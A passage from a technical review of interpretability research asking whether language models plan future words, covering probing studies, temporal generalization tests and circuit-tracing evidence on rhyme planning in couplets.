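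A decoder trained on several positions can use position itself as a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for this in probes that predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning, copied into another run, leads to the right answer. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes for the main layers beat the shuffled-label control, with an average margin in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. In couplets, lines that end in "rabbit" may tend to be longer than those that end in "habit", and shuffling labels within positions would help detect a decoder that relies on this difference.

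A model with random weights is a weak control because a trained model attends to rhyme words, which makes their sound easier to decode at the line break even if the model never uses that information later. A harder test is to take a trained model that rhymes badly and give it couplets written by a better one. If the weaker model's activations predict the endings as well as the better model's do, the better model's ability to rhyme does not explain the result.

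Decoding before the cue is a useful check on the whole pipeline. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, decoders of sentence type stayed at chance in every layer until the clause that reveals the type, as they should. Before "grab it", a decoder can use information about the carrot but not about the rhyme.

Researchers also often hold out whole words or word pairs to test whether a decoder has learned something general. Scores below chance on these held-out items need careful interpretation. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether activations record who plays which role in a sentence. Probes trained on pairs such as doctor and nurse had accuracies of about 0.28 to 0.32 on a new pair at the end of the sentence, well below chance. Probes on the full stream worked on new pairs at the position of the person's name. The paper attributes the reversal at the end of the sentence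 to the probing set-up, because the reversal was about equally strong in every part of the activations.

Finally, error bars should come from resampling first lines rather than individual couplets, because continuations of the same first line are not independent. Ma and Rui took this approach for their interventions, drawing 20 samples from each of five pairs of prompts and resampling the pairs. For a rate of 63%, their interval runs from 48% to 78%. The usual 95% interval for 100 independent samples would run from about 53% to 72%.

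### What replaces autocorrelation

A transformer's activations don't have the blurring over time that makes neighbouring moments similar in brain recordings, and running the same text twice gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Activations at different positions still resemble each other for other reasons.

The main one is shared context. Every position after "grab it" can attend to it, so the activations at all of them may encode its sound. Positions in the same couplet also share a topic, a style and an author. This variation between couplets makes up much of the noise in the worked example, and it is correlated across positions, so everything written from one first line has to stay on the same side of the split between training and testing.

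Repeated tokens add to the resemblance, especially in early layers. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared each text's early-layer state with its own endpoint and the endpoints of other texts. At the first layer measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 36% of the other texts remained competitive if they ended on the same token, but only 6% if they did not. For couplets, this problem is greatest just before the rhyme. If "starving" usually precedes "rabbit" and "powerful" usually precedes "habit", the output decoder can learn the adjectives instead of the endings. The researcher should match the last token before the rhyme across the two endings. Projecting out the token's embedding is weaker because it removes only one direction, and the model may represent the token along others.

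Two corrections that Azizpour and colleagues used on speech would also apply to a transformer, with the same limitations. The researcher can regress the embeddings of earlier words out of the activations, and discard word pairs that occur in both training and test couplets.

The stream also contains large components that have little to do with any particular word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the part of the activations made up of words the model was disposed to say never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Suppose every state consists of a shared part of length 10 and a word-specific part of length 3, orthogonal to it. Even if the word-specific parts at two positions are orthogonal to each other, the cosine similarity of the full states is $100/109 = 0.92$. Subtracting the average state at each position and layer removes the shared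 part that causes this high similarity.

Such a constant offset doesn't change a linear decoder's AUC, but large variation between couplets can lower it even when the code has not changed. For example, a decoder might have a weight of 1 on the axis that separates the endings (means of ±1, standard deviation of 1) and a stray weight of 0.2 on an irrelevant axis. If the standard deviation along the irrelevant axis is 1 at training, the AUC is 0.92. If it is 20 at the test position, the AUC falls to 0.63. Rescaling each direction by its spread at the test position reduces this problem and requires no labels.

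Even a code that really is shared can be a by-product of training. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways training can create a feature at a given position. The feature may help predict the next token, or it may help later positions that attend to it, which they call pre-caching. It may also appear because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation useful at one position also runs at others, which they call circuit sharing.

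To test this, they trained small transformers on sequences whose first half is random and whose second half repeats the most frequent token so far. That token doesn't help predict the next one in the first half, but the models represented it there anyway. The representation was weakest when training prevented both pre-caching and circuit sharing. By analogy, circuits that prepare "rabbit" at the step that produces it may also run at position 3 and leave a representation there that the model never uses.

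### Plans the test can miss

A matrix without transfer does not rule out planning, as the monkeys' prepared reaches showed. In a transformer, the most important exception is retrieval, in which an attention head copies the planned word from an earlier position when it is needed. Decoding can then be at chance at the middle positions. It may also fail in the lower layers at the emission step, because the word is not present there until the layer where the head copies it in.

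Retrieval can also hide the link between the two ends of the line. Leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, a head that attends from position 6 to position 0 adds $\alpha\,W_{OV}h_0$ to the stream at position 6. Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies and in what form. An output decoder $w$ responds to this addition with

$$w\cdot(\alpha\,W_{OV}\,h_0) = \alpha\,(W_{OV}^{\top}w)\cdot h_0.$$

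The relevant direction at the line break is thus $W_{OV}^{\top}w$, which may be at right angles to $w$. If it is, the output decoder would score 0.50 at the line break even if the emission step got the word from there. A researcher can test for this by computing $W_{OV}^{\top}w$ for each head that attends to the line break and using it as a decoder at position 0. If a head's decoder succeeds, the line break stores the word in a form that the head can convert into the output code.

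Persistence in a transformer requires attention. The stream at position 3 starts from the token "was", so any trace of "rabbit" there must have come from an earlier position. It may have come directly from the line break, or the positions in between may have relayed it. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two heads that attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second, though the heads affect the output at only some of those positions. Such heads could write the same code into the stream at every position in the line. The matrix would then show persistence in the sense used here, but it could not show whether the code was retrieved repeatedly from the line break or relayed from one position to another.

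Codes can also change from layer to layer. In the Sudoku model, probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed in later layers, while those trained on layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another's layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division in a much deeper model, where the directions that encode preferences in layers 2 to 17 are nearly at right angles to those in layers 29 to 59. A plan could form in layer 15 at the line break and match the emission step only in layer 40, or only after a rotation. Comparing every layer with every other would detect the match in layer 40, but not a match that requires a rotation.

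The Jacobian lens, the reading tool behind the experiment with citrus fruits, offers one way to correct for rotation. For each layer, it averages over many texts the effect that a small change in the stream has on the final layer, at the same position and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}\right].$$

The row of $W_U J_\ell$ for "rabbit" is then a decoder at layer $\ell$. It needs no couplets for training, so it cannot learn which cue goes with which rhyme. But the average mixes effects on the current output ($t'=t$) with effects on later outputs ($t'>t$), so the lens has a single direction for each word, whether the model will say it now or later. To test whether the model represents the two cases the same way, a researcher would have to compute a separate average for each.

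A plan may also be more abstract than the label. Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained probes to read which digit was in each cell, and accuracy peaked at 80%. Probes for whether a digit was present in a row, column or box were perfect, so the model had organized the information around the rules of Sudoku rather than single cells. A language model might likewise represent "an animal" and "rhymes with grab it" at the line break and settle on "rabbit" later. The test should therefore include decoders for the sound and the broad meaning as well as the word, and use the crossed design to control for the cue.

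Words that span several tokens are a further problem. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) found that, in models trained on arithmetic, a linear probe at the equals sign could read only the first digit the model had to write if each digit of the result was a separate token. When the whole result was one token, all three digits were decodable by the last layer. If a tokenizer splits "rabbit" into "rab" and "bit", the model may need to prepare only "rab" in advance, so a decoder for the whole word could fail. Using only single-token words avoids this but favours common words. The Jacobian lens in its basic form is also limited to single-token words.

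### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the scores have passed the controls above. As in the study of visual working memory, a code counts as changed only if the off-diagonal score is clearly below both matching diagonal scores. None of the results shows that the model uses the early representation.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No decoder at the line break beats the text baseline | No detectable early representation of the word | Whether there is a plan that is abstract, nonlinear or spread over several tokens |
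| The line break beats the baseline, but no decoder transfers in either direction | Early information about the word, in a different code | Whether the model converts one code into the other, as motor cortex seems to do with a prepared reach |
| Transfer between rhyme families, but 0.50 within them | A shared code for the rhyme sound | Whether the sound is a plan or an echo of the cue |
| Transfer within families, but clearly below both diagonal scores | Partly overlapping codes for the word | What the parts that differ represent |
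| Full transfer within families between the line break and the emission step, with nothing in between | A shared code without persistence, as retrieval would produce | Whether the emission step fetches the word or works it out again |
| Full transfer within families at every position | A shared code that persists | Whether the code arrives by relay or by repeated retrieval |
| The input decoder transfers to the line break, but the output decoder does not | An early representation like that of a word already read | Whether a related word earlier in the text explains it |
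| Transfer begins only partway along the line | A representation that forms as the line takes shape | Whether the model chose the word or the words so far left few options |

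## Probing studies: can a future token be read from earlier activations?

Researchers have trained probes to predict future tokens from language models' activations since at least 2023, and over short distances the probes do better than simple word statistics. But nearly all of these studies fit a new probe for each position or distance, which fills only the diagonal of the temporal generalization matrix. Their results show how far ahead activations contain information about future tokens, and some help explain why.

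### Reading several tokens from one vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single residual-stream vector reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, on passages from the Pile, its training data. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". At "in", the model is about to output "New", and Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether "York" can also be read from the vector at that position.

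Their simplest method is a linear map. For each layer $\ell$ and each distance $N$, they fitted a matrix that turns the vector at position $T$ into an estimate of the final-layer vector $N$ positions later:

$$\hat{h}_{T+N}^{(L)} = M_{\ell,N}\,h_T^{(\ell)}.$$

The model's own unembedding then converts the estimate into a token. In another method, Pal and colleagues copied the vector from "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model decode it by continuing the text. They also trained prompts for this purpose, each made of ten vectors instead of words.

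The trained prompts worked best, especially in the middle layers. They recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that uses only statistics on which tokens tend to follow which.

The 48% overstates what one vector contains, because the model also reads the true tokens in between. When it predicts "York", it has both the vector from "in" and the word "New". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% when the model's confidence in its next token was above 90%, but 26% when it was below 30%. Much of the success may therefore come from near-fixed phrases like "New York City". The rhyme in the carrot couplet is much further from the line break than "York" is from "in", and Ma and Rui found that probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary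 text did no better than predictions based on word frequencies.

The linear map has the same limitation as the one Elsayed and colleagues fitted between preparation and movement in monkeys. It can succeed even if the early and late codes are orthogonal, because training can find any linear transformation that links the two vectors. Replacing $M_{\ell,N}$ with the identity matrix would make this a transfer test, because "York" would then have to be decodable by applying the unembedding directly to the early vector.

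### Stored for later, or useful later by accident

A successful probe does not show why the information is there. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. Under the first, called pre-caching, a model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions. Under the second, called breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later as well.

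The two explanations differ in what training rewards. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the prediction error at position $j$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to

$$\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j>i$ change the computation at one position to improve a later prediction. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training doesn't adjust the computation at those positions to help later predictions. If it predicts text much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

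They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. The model reads a sequence of random numbers $x_n$, each with a switch $z_n$ that is on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). At each position it has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

The model has to copy the current number when the switch is off and add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sum is easy if the model has already computed and stored $\sin(10x_n)$ at each position, even though this value never affects the answer at that position. Computing all ten sines at the position where the sum is needed is much harder for a two-layer network. The table shows the errors, adjusted for how often the switch is on. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26.

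| Training | Switch on 1% of the time | 10% | 30% | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Probes confirmed that the ordinary models computed $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer. A linear probe could not have computed the sine from $x_n$, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ are almost completely uncorrelated. The model stores the sine even when $p=0.01$, where the chance that none of the next ten positions needs it is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

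The effect was much smaller on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on short passages of web text. The average error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training did not reward storing information for later. This favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis, at least in a model of this size.

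The gap widened with scale in Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This comparison is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues started from models that had already gone through ordinary training. Some of the gap may reflect how hard it is to undo what the larger models had learned.

These averages also provide little evidence about rhyme. Rhyme words make up a tiny share of web text, so a model could prepare every one in advance with almost no effect on its average error. A transfer test would not settle whether the model prepares them, either. If the sound of "grab it" helps a model choose words throughout the line, a decoder for that sound could work at every position even if the model stored nothing for later use.

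### Tracing individual features through training

Rofin and colleagues made the comparison for single features, measuring how much next-token prediction (direct influence), pre-caching and circuit sharing each contribute to a feature. They trained a small model and fitted a linear probe for the feature at one layer and position. They then retrained the model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. At every step they split the update into three parts, one for each influence, and recorded how far each part moved the feature towards its final form.

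They applied this to a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that such models represent the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes could read these squares, though less well than the squares that do. For the squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74), while pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both had a positive influence. Circuit sharing had the larger estimated influence, so a feature with no immediate use isn't necessarily there because the model will need it later.

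In small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29. That gap is about six times the one in GPT-2, even though these models were smaller, so model size alone cannot determine how much pre-caching matters. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. Pre-caching clearly affected a different feature, which recorded how far into the story a passage came from.

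The most relevant experiment for planning used Gemma 2 2B, a model too large to retrain. Rofin and colleagues took its features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the residual stream as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. They removed one feature at a time and computed

$$Q = \frac{\text{change in all later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}.$$

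A high $Q$ suggests a pre-cached feature. Rofin and colleagues also fitted linear maps that predict tokens up to five steps ahead, much as Pal and colleagues had done, and checked which features the maps relied on. The maps relied more on features with a low $Q$, whereas they should have relied mainly on features with a high $Q$ if look-ahead came from stored plans. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

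The evidence is strong for ordinary text, but it doesn't extend easily to couplets. The maps learned to predict what comes next in the Pile, so training did little to encourage the use of a feature that matters only at the end of a rhyming line. A few such features would also hardly affect a correlation across thousands of others.

### How far ahead the information reaches

How far ahead a model's activations carry information seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Activations have too many dimensions for mutual information to be computed directly, so they trained a network to compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes. They then compared the code for everything computed over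 the prompt, except in the last layer, with the code for the final-layer state at each later step, which links early activations to the steps at which tokens are produced.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks. In one, the model continues sentences from an artificial grammar. The mutual information was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten steps later. In another, the model reads a list of connections between numbered nodes and writes a route from node 1 to node 2. The mutual information stayed high along the route. On short routes, the prompt activations were even more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal. They also suggest that there is less uncertainty about the later node, which must connect directly to node 2.

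Each route-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, a normally trained model's prompt activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it did not take as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was 1.45. If something similar happens in couplets, the activations at the line break might represent both "rabbit" and "habit". A decoder that has to tell the two apart could then score poorly even though the model had narrowed its options to those two words.

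Mutual information cannot show whether two states use the same code. For any reversible transformations $f$ and $g$,

$$I\big(f(X);\,g(Y)\big) = I(X;Y).$$

Rotating the later state by 90° would leave the true mutual information unchanged, while a decoder transferred from the earlier state could fall to chance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues consider this invariance an advantage, which it is for measuring how far ahead information reaches. The measure also has a version of the label problem, since the prompt shapes both the earlier and later activations.

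### Reading the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for information about whole paragraphs. They count a model as planning if upcoming content can be read from its activations, which is the weakest of the four claims about a future word. They mainly used Llama-3.2-3B and took its activations at the blank line between two paragraphs.

One decoder copies the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and has the model continue from there. The other uses a linear map to turn the activations into a vector, which a separate program converts to text. The decoded texts were scored for similarity in meaning to the paragraph the model had actually written, with identical texts scoring 1.

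| Text compared with the real paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Written from an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Written from the copied activations | 0.43 |
| Written after seeing the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Decoded with the linear map | 0.55 |
| Written again with the full context | 0.82 |

The activations at the break thus carried about as much information as five tokens of the paragraph, mostly about its subject. The linear map produced text in the same or a related field 76% of the time, but text that shared details and some supporting facts only 3% of the time. A similar map from the end of the prompt to an outline of the whole response did even worse on details.

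However, the subject may have come from the instructions. The prompts described the text to write and listed topics to cover, so the model could have looked up the next topic when it reached the break. That requires much less than composing a paragraph in advance.

Pochinkov and colleagues used the same decoder at many positions. They had Gemma-2-9B write paragraphs on two unrelated topics, then copied the activations from each position within ten tokens of the break into an empty prompt and let the model continue. The continuation's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model forms its plan for a paragraph mostly when it reaches that paragraph.

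The low score before the break is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that continues from the middle of a paragraph will finish that paragraph first, so the decoder could miss information about the next topic even if it was present. The high score after the break is expected, because by then the model has started writing about the second topic and those words are in its context.

### The animal in the story

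Probes have also predicted specific words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. They trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes were neural networks with one hidden layer, and their possible outputs were the four animals each model used most often.

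The probes did clearly better than chance in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also worked, though less accurately, on stories from a collection they had not been trained on. Dong and colleagues got similar results for five other properties of a response, including its length and a multiple-choice answer that the model had to explain before giving. They concluded that models plan parts of their responses as soon as they have read the prompt.

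Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. In Llama-3-8B, which the original experiment also used, their probes had F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. Scores in the Qwen3 models ranged from below 0.5 to about 0.6.

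They then paired prompts that had led to different animals. While the model continued the first story, they replaced its activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with those from the second story. If the model used what the probe had read there to choose the animal, the second story's animal should have appeared. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30%, even though the swap also guaranteed that the response began with the second story's first token.

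So a probe can predict the animal well from a position that has little effect on which animal the model writes. The most likely explanation is that the first sentence of a story makes some animals more probable than others. The probe can detect this at the end of the prompt, while the model can attend to the sentence itself when it writes the animal. The experiment doesn't rule out a plan spread over several positions, because Hanna and Ameisen replaced only one. They acknowledge that several features might determine the animal together, and that the replacement had more effect in Llama-3-8B than in the other models.

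They also doubt that the model prepares for the animal in the way their definition of planning requires. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and those adjectives fit many other animals. Dong and colleagues give a less generic example, "a chatty parrot", but a model could just as well write "chatty" first and then choose an animal that talks.

Dong and colleagues came close to a transfer test when they applied their trained probes at evenly spaced points in the response. The last point was the emission step, the token just before the animal. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, followed by more local writing, and then a clearer plan as the context builds up.

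The probes were trained on activations from the end of the prompt and from responses cut off at random, several tokens before the animal. This curve would be one row of a temporal generalization matrix only if all the training activations had come from the end of the prompt. Training on activations inside responses could help explain why the probes' performance recovered near the end. Words like "chatty" could also reveal the animal by then. The dip in the middle is just as hard to interpret without probes trained there, because it could mean either that the information had weakened or that its encoding had changed.

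### Has anyone tested a decoder across positions?

The table shows where each study trained and tested its decoders.

| Study | Source of the decoder | Where the researchers tested it | Part of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | A new map for each layer and distance | Same layer and distance | Diagonal |
| Rofin and colleagues | A new probe for each layer and position | Same layer and position | Diagonal |
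| Ma and Rui | A new probe for each layer and position | Same layer and position | Diagonal |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | None (mutual information) | Prompt against later emission steps | None |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | The model itself, with no training | Positions around a paragraph break | None, since no position supplies the decoder |
| Dong and colleagues | Prompt ends and partial responses together | From the start of the response to the emission step | A blurred row |
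| Giulianelli and colleagues | A new classifier for each step | Every step | All of it, for grammatical number in an LSTM |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to train a decoder at the position where a transformer produces a word and test it at earlier positions, or do the reverse. Such a result may exist in an appendix or under another name. Kniazev and Fijalkow moved probes between positions in their Sudoku transformer, but those probes decoded facts about digits already on the grid.

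Results on the diagonal, where each probe is trained and tested at the same position, can still be evidence against persistence. If the same code for "rabbit" were present at full strength throughout the line, a new probe trained at any position should find it. Ma and Rui's probes in large models did much worse just after the line break than at it, so any code that persists there is probably weaker or harder for a linear probe to read.

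Anyone who has saved the activations and trained a probe at each position, including the step where the token is produced, could fill in the missing cells with little extra computation.

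## Circuit studies: is the same feature active at both steps?

Circuit studies can compare the line break with the emission step without training a probe. They split a model's activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept, and trace how the features affect one another. If a "rabbit" feature were active both at the line break and at "starving", the emission step, the two positions would share a representation of the word. The published studies have not reported this for any planned rhyme word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, different features are active at the two positions, and in the Qwen-3 models the features that recur mostly stand for the sound of the rhyme.

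### Features as ready-made decoders

Most of these studies use a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward network. For an input $h$, feature $i$ has the activity

$$z_i = f(e_i\cdot h + b_i)$$

and adds $z_i d_i$ to the transcoder's output. The encoder vector $e_i$ determines what the feature responds to, the decoder vector $d_i$ determines what it contributes, and $f$ sets weak responses to zero. Training penalizes activity, so only a small share of the features respond to any given token. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, or after the words that its decoder vector promotes.

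A feature's encoder vector is the same at every position, so it acts as a single decoder from the line break to the emission step. The feature's activity along a line is therefore much like one row of a temporal generalization matrix. Like the Jacobian lens, the encoder vector needs no training on couplets.

An inactive feature is harder to interpret, because the information may still be present along the feature's direction. Suppose that $e_i\cdot h$ averages 2 when a couplet is going to end in "rabbit" and 0 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the feature is active only above 4. The feature will almost never be active, but a linear decoder along the same direction would have an AUC above 0.99.

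Two features with different names can also have similar encoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues found synonym and antonym features with opposite functions, but every synonym encoder had a positive dot product with every antonym encoder. In a review of circuit tracing by several research groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. Different features at two positions are therefore evidence that the codes differ, but they do not show by how much.

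To find the features behind a particular word, researchers draw an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for Claude. The researchers work backwards from the output token, calculating how much each active feature directly raised the activity of later ones. They hold the model's attention patterns fixed to keep these effects linear, so the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended there. The graph also describes a substitute for the model, so the researchers test its predictions by changing features in the model itself.

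### "Rabbit" at the line break in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features and traced the word "rabbit" back from the end of the couplet. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for the rhyme sound. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then activate another group at the last position before the rhyme, which they call *say "rabbit"* features because they promote the token "rabbit" as output.

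The features that promote the word when the model produces it differ from those at the line break. According to a note in the paper, the planned-word features are active only at the line break, which is evidence against the representation persisting in this poem. Both observations count only features that cross their activation thresholds, so a weaker form of the same representation could still be present along the line.

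The code at the line break seems closer to the input code. Lindsey and colleagues steered the model with a "green" feature that had played the same planning role in another poem. This feature is also active on the word "green" itself in many kinds of text, including when it is misspelled. If "rabbit" works the same way, the model represents the coming word at the line break much as it would after reading it. A decoder trained at position 7, where the model reads "rabbit" back in, might then succeed at the line break even if one trained at the emission step failed.

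A steering experiment on the carrot couplet fits this account. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added the "green" feature at one position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. If the model represented "green" the same way when planning it as when about to produce it, adding the feature just before the final word should also have made the model output "green". But the experiment covers only one poem, and Jacopin points out that the paper doesn't report the steering strength.

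The planned word also affects the words before it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced what led the model to write "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", they found the same "rabbit" features at the line break, where they promoted features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit" instead. The model seems to use the stored word at least twice, to choose "like" and then to choose "rabbit".

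In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added a "rabbit" or "green" feature at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." One example they list as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare". This suggests that the feature represents a meaning at least as much as a particular token, and a decoder for the exact word would score that line as a failure.

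Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for the other planned words, or that the model does not always plan. The 70% figure is therefore evidence of what the model does with a planned word that researchers supply, not of how often it plans. The researchers also chose their case studies from the roughly one-quarter of prompts on which the method gave a satisfying explanation.

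### From "Sally" to *say "Sally"*

A transcoder feature reads and writes at only one position, so the link from "rabbit" at the line break to *say "rabbit"* six positions later has to run through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar link in the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally".

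"Sally" features are active where the name first appears. A small set of attention heads carries this information to the second "Aunt", where it activates *say "Sally"* features. The heads attend to the name partly because features there mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed those features from the input that determines where the heads attend, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

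In this example, attention turns the code for a word already read into the code for a word about to be produced. A head can do this even if the two codes are at right angles, as in the earlier calculation for retrieval. If a model represents "rabbit" at the line break as if it had read the word, it could use the same copying heads to retrieve it. This is a plausible explanation of the couplet, but the "Sally" example involves no planning, and the heads there copy a word that is already in the text.

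### Choosing "an" for an accountant

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, and each feature writes only to its own layer. They first tested planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant", so it needs some information about the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an".

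All the models were good at producing "a", the more common article. The two smallest always chose it, and only the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Not knowing the noun does not fully explain the errors. On a similar task about the number of animals left, the smaller models gave the right number after either "is" or "are", which led to phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

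In the largest model, "accountant" features are active at "is". They activate features that promote the beginning of "accountant" and others that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it much more likely in cases where a model had failed. Boosting random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, so the "accountant" features work largely through later features rather than by promoting "an" directly.

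The planning features respond to the planned word whether or not it is still to come, which again resembles an input code. But the prompts end at "is", where the model outputs "an". The model produces "accountant" one position later, and the graph does not include that step. The experiment therefore shows an early representation that the model uses, but does not test whether the same features are active when the model produces the noun.

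### Fetching a rhyme near the end of the line

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had a Qwen-3 model with 32 billion parameters write 985 first lines and had the five smaller models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting matches in the vowel alone. The researchers then traced the final word in up to 100 successful couplets per model.

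In the larger models, the process runs as follows:

1. At the end of the first line, the model has features for the rhyme sound and features that mark the end of a line of poetry.
2. It writes the early part of the second line with little sign of planning.
3. As the second line nears its end, features that mark this stage become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line.
4. Attention brings the rhyme sound forward, where it activates similar sound features.
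5. These stay active until the model outputs a rhyming word.

One example is the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model represents the sound "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and retrieves them about halfway through the second line.

Several interventions support this account. Boosting the near-end features early in the line made all but the smallest model produce the rhyme more than two words too soon. Suppressing these features reduced the rhyme rate to below 20% on couplets that those models had originally rhymed every time. Redirecting the attention of just five heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, though by less.

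This is the closest any circuit study comes to finding the same code at both ends of the line, but the code represents a sound. Hanna and Ameisen identify the sound features by the tokens that activate them most, which are short and share a vowel or final consonant. The features at the end of the first line therefore respond to the sound of a word the model has just read, such as "stayed". Similar features at the emission step show that the model has carried that sound forward, but not that it had chosen "laid" in advance.

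Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these features determine the rhyme by suppressing them at the end of the first line and boosting the features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets their definition of forward planning, although an early sound feature specifies the coming word less precisely than an early "rabbit" feature does.

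Evidence for backward planning was weak. In the two largest models, steering changed the words in the middle of the line more than random sampling did. To see whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the steered model finish each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either, so the new wording had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

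In a minority of couplets, the model had something more like a word-level plan. A feature that promotes a particular word, such as "night", became active before the model produced a phrase like "in the night". Steering with such features on fragments of children's stories sometimes added a suitable phrase, as in "She saw a cat in the night". But at most 10% of the steered texts contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted their wording to it. If these features remain active until the word appears, they would be an output code that persists, but only across a short phrase.

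### Gemma: a shared sound and a search for output words

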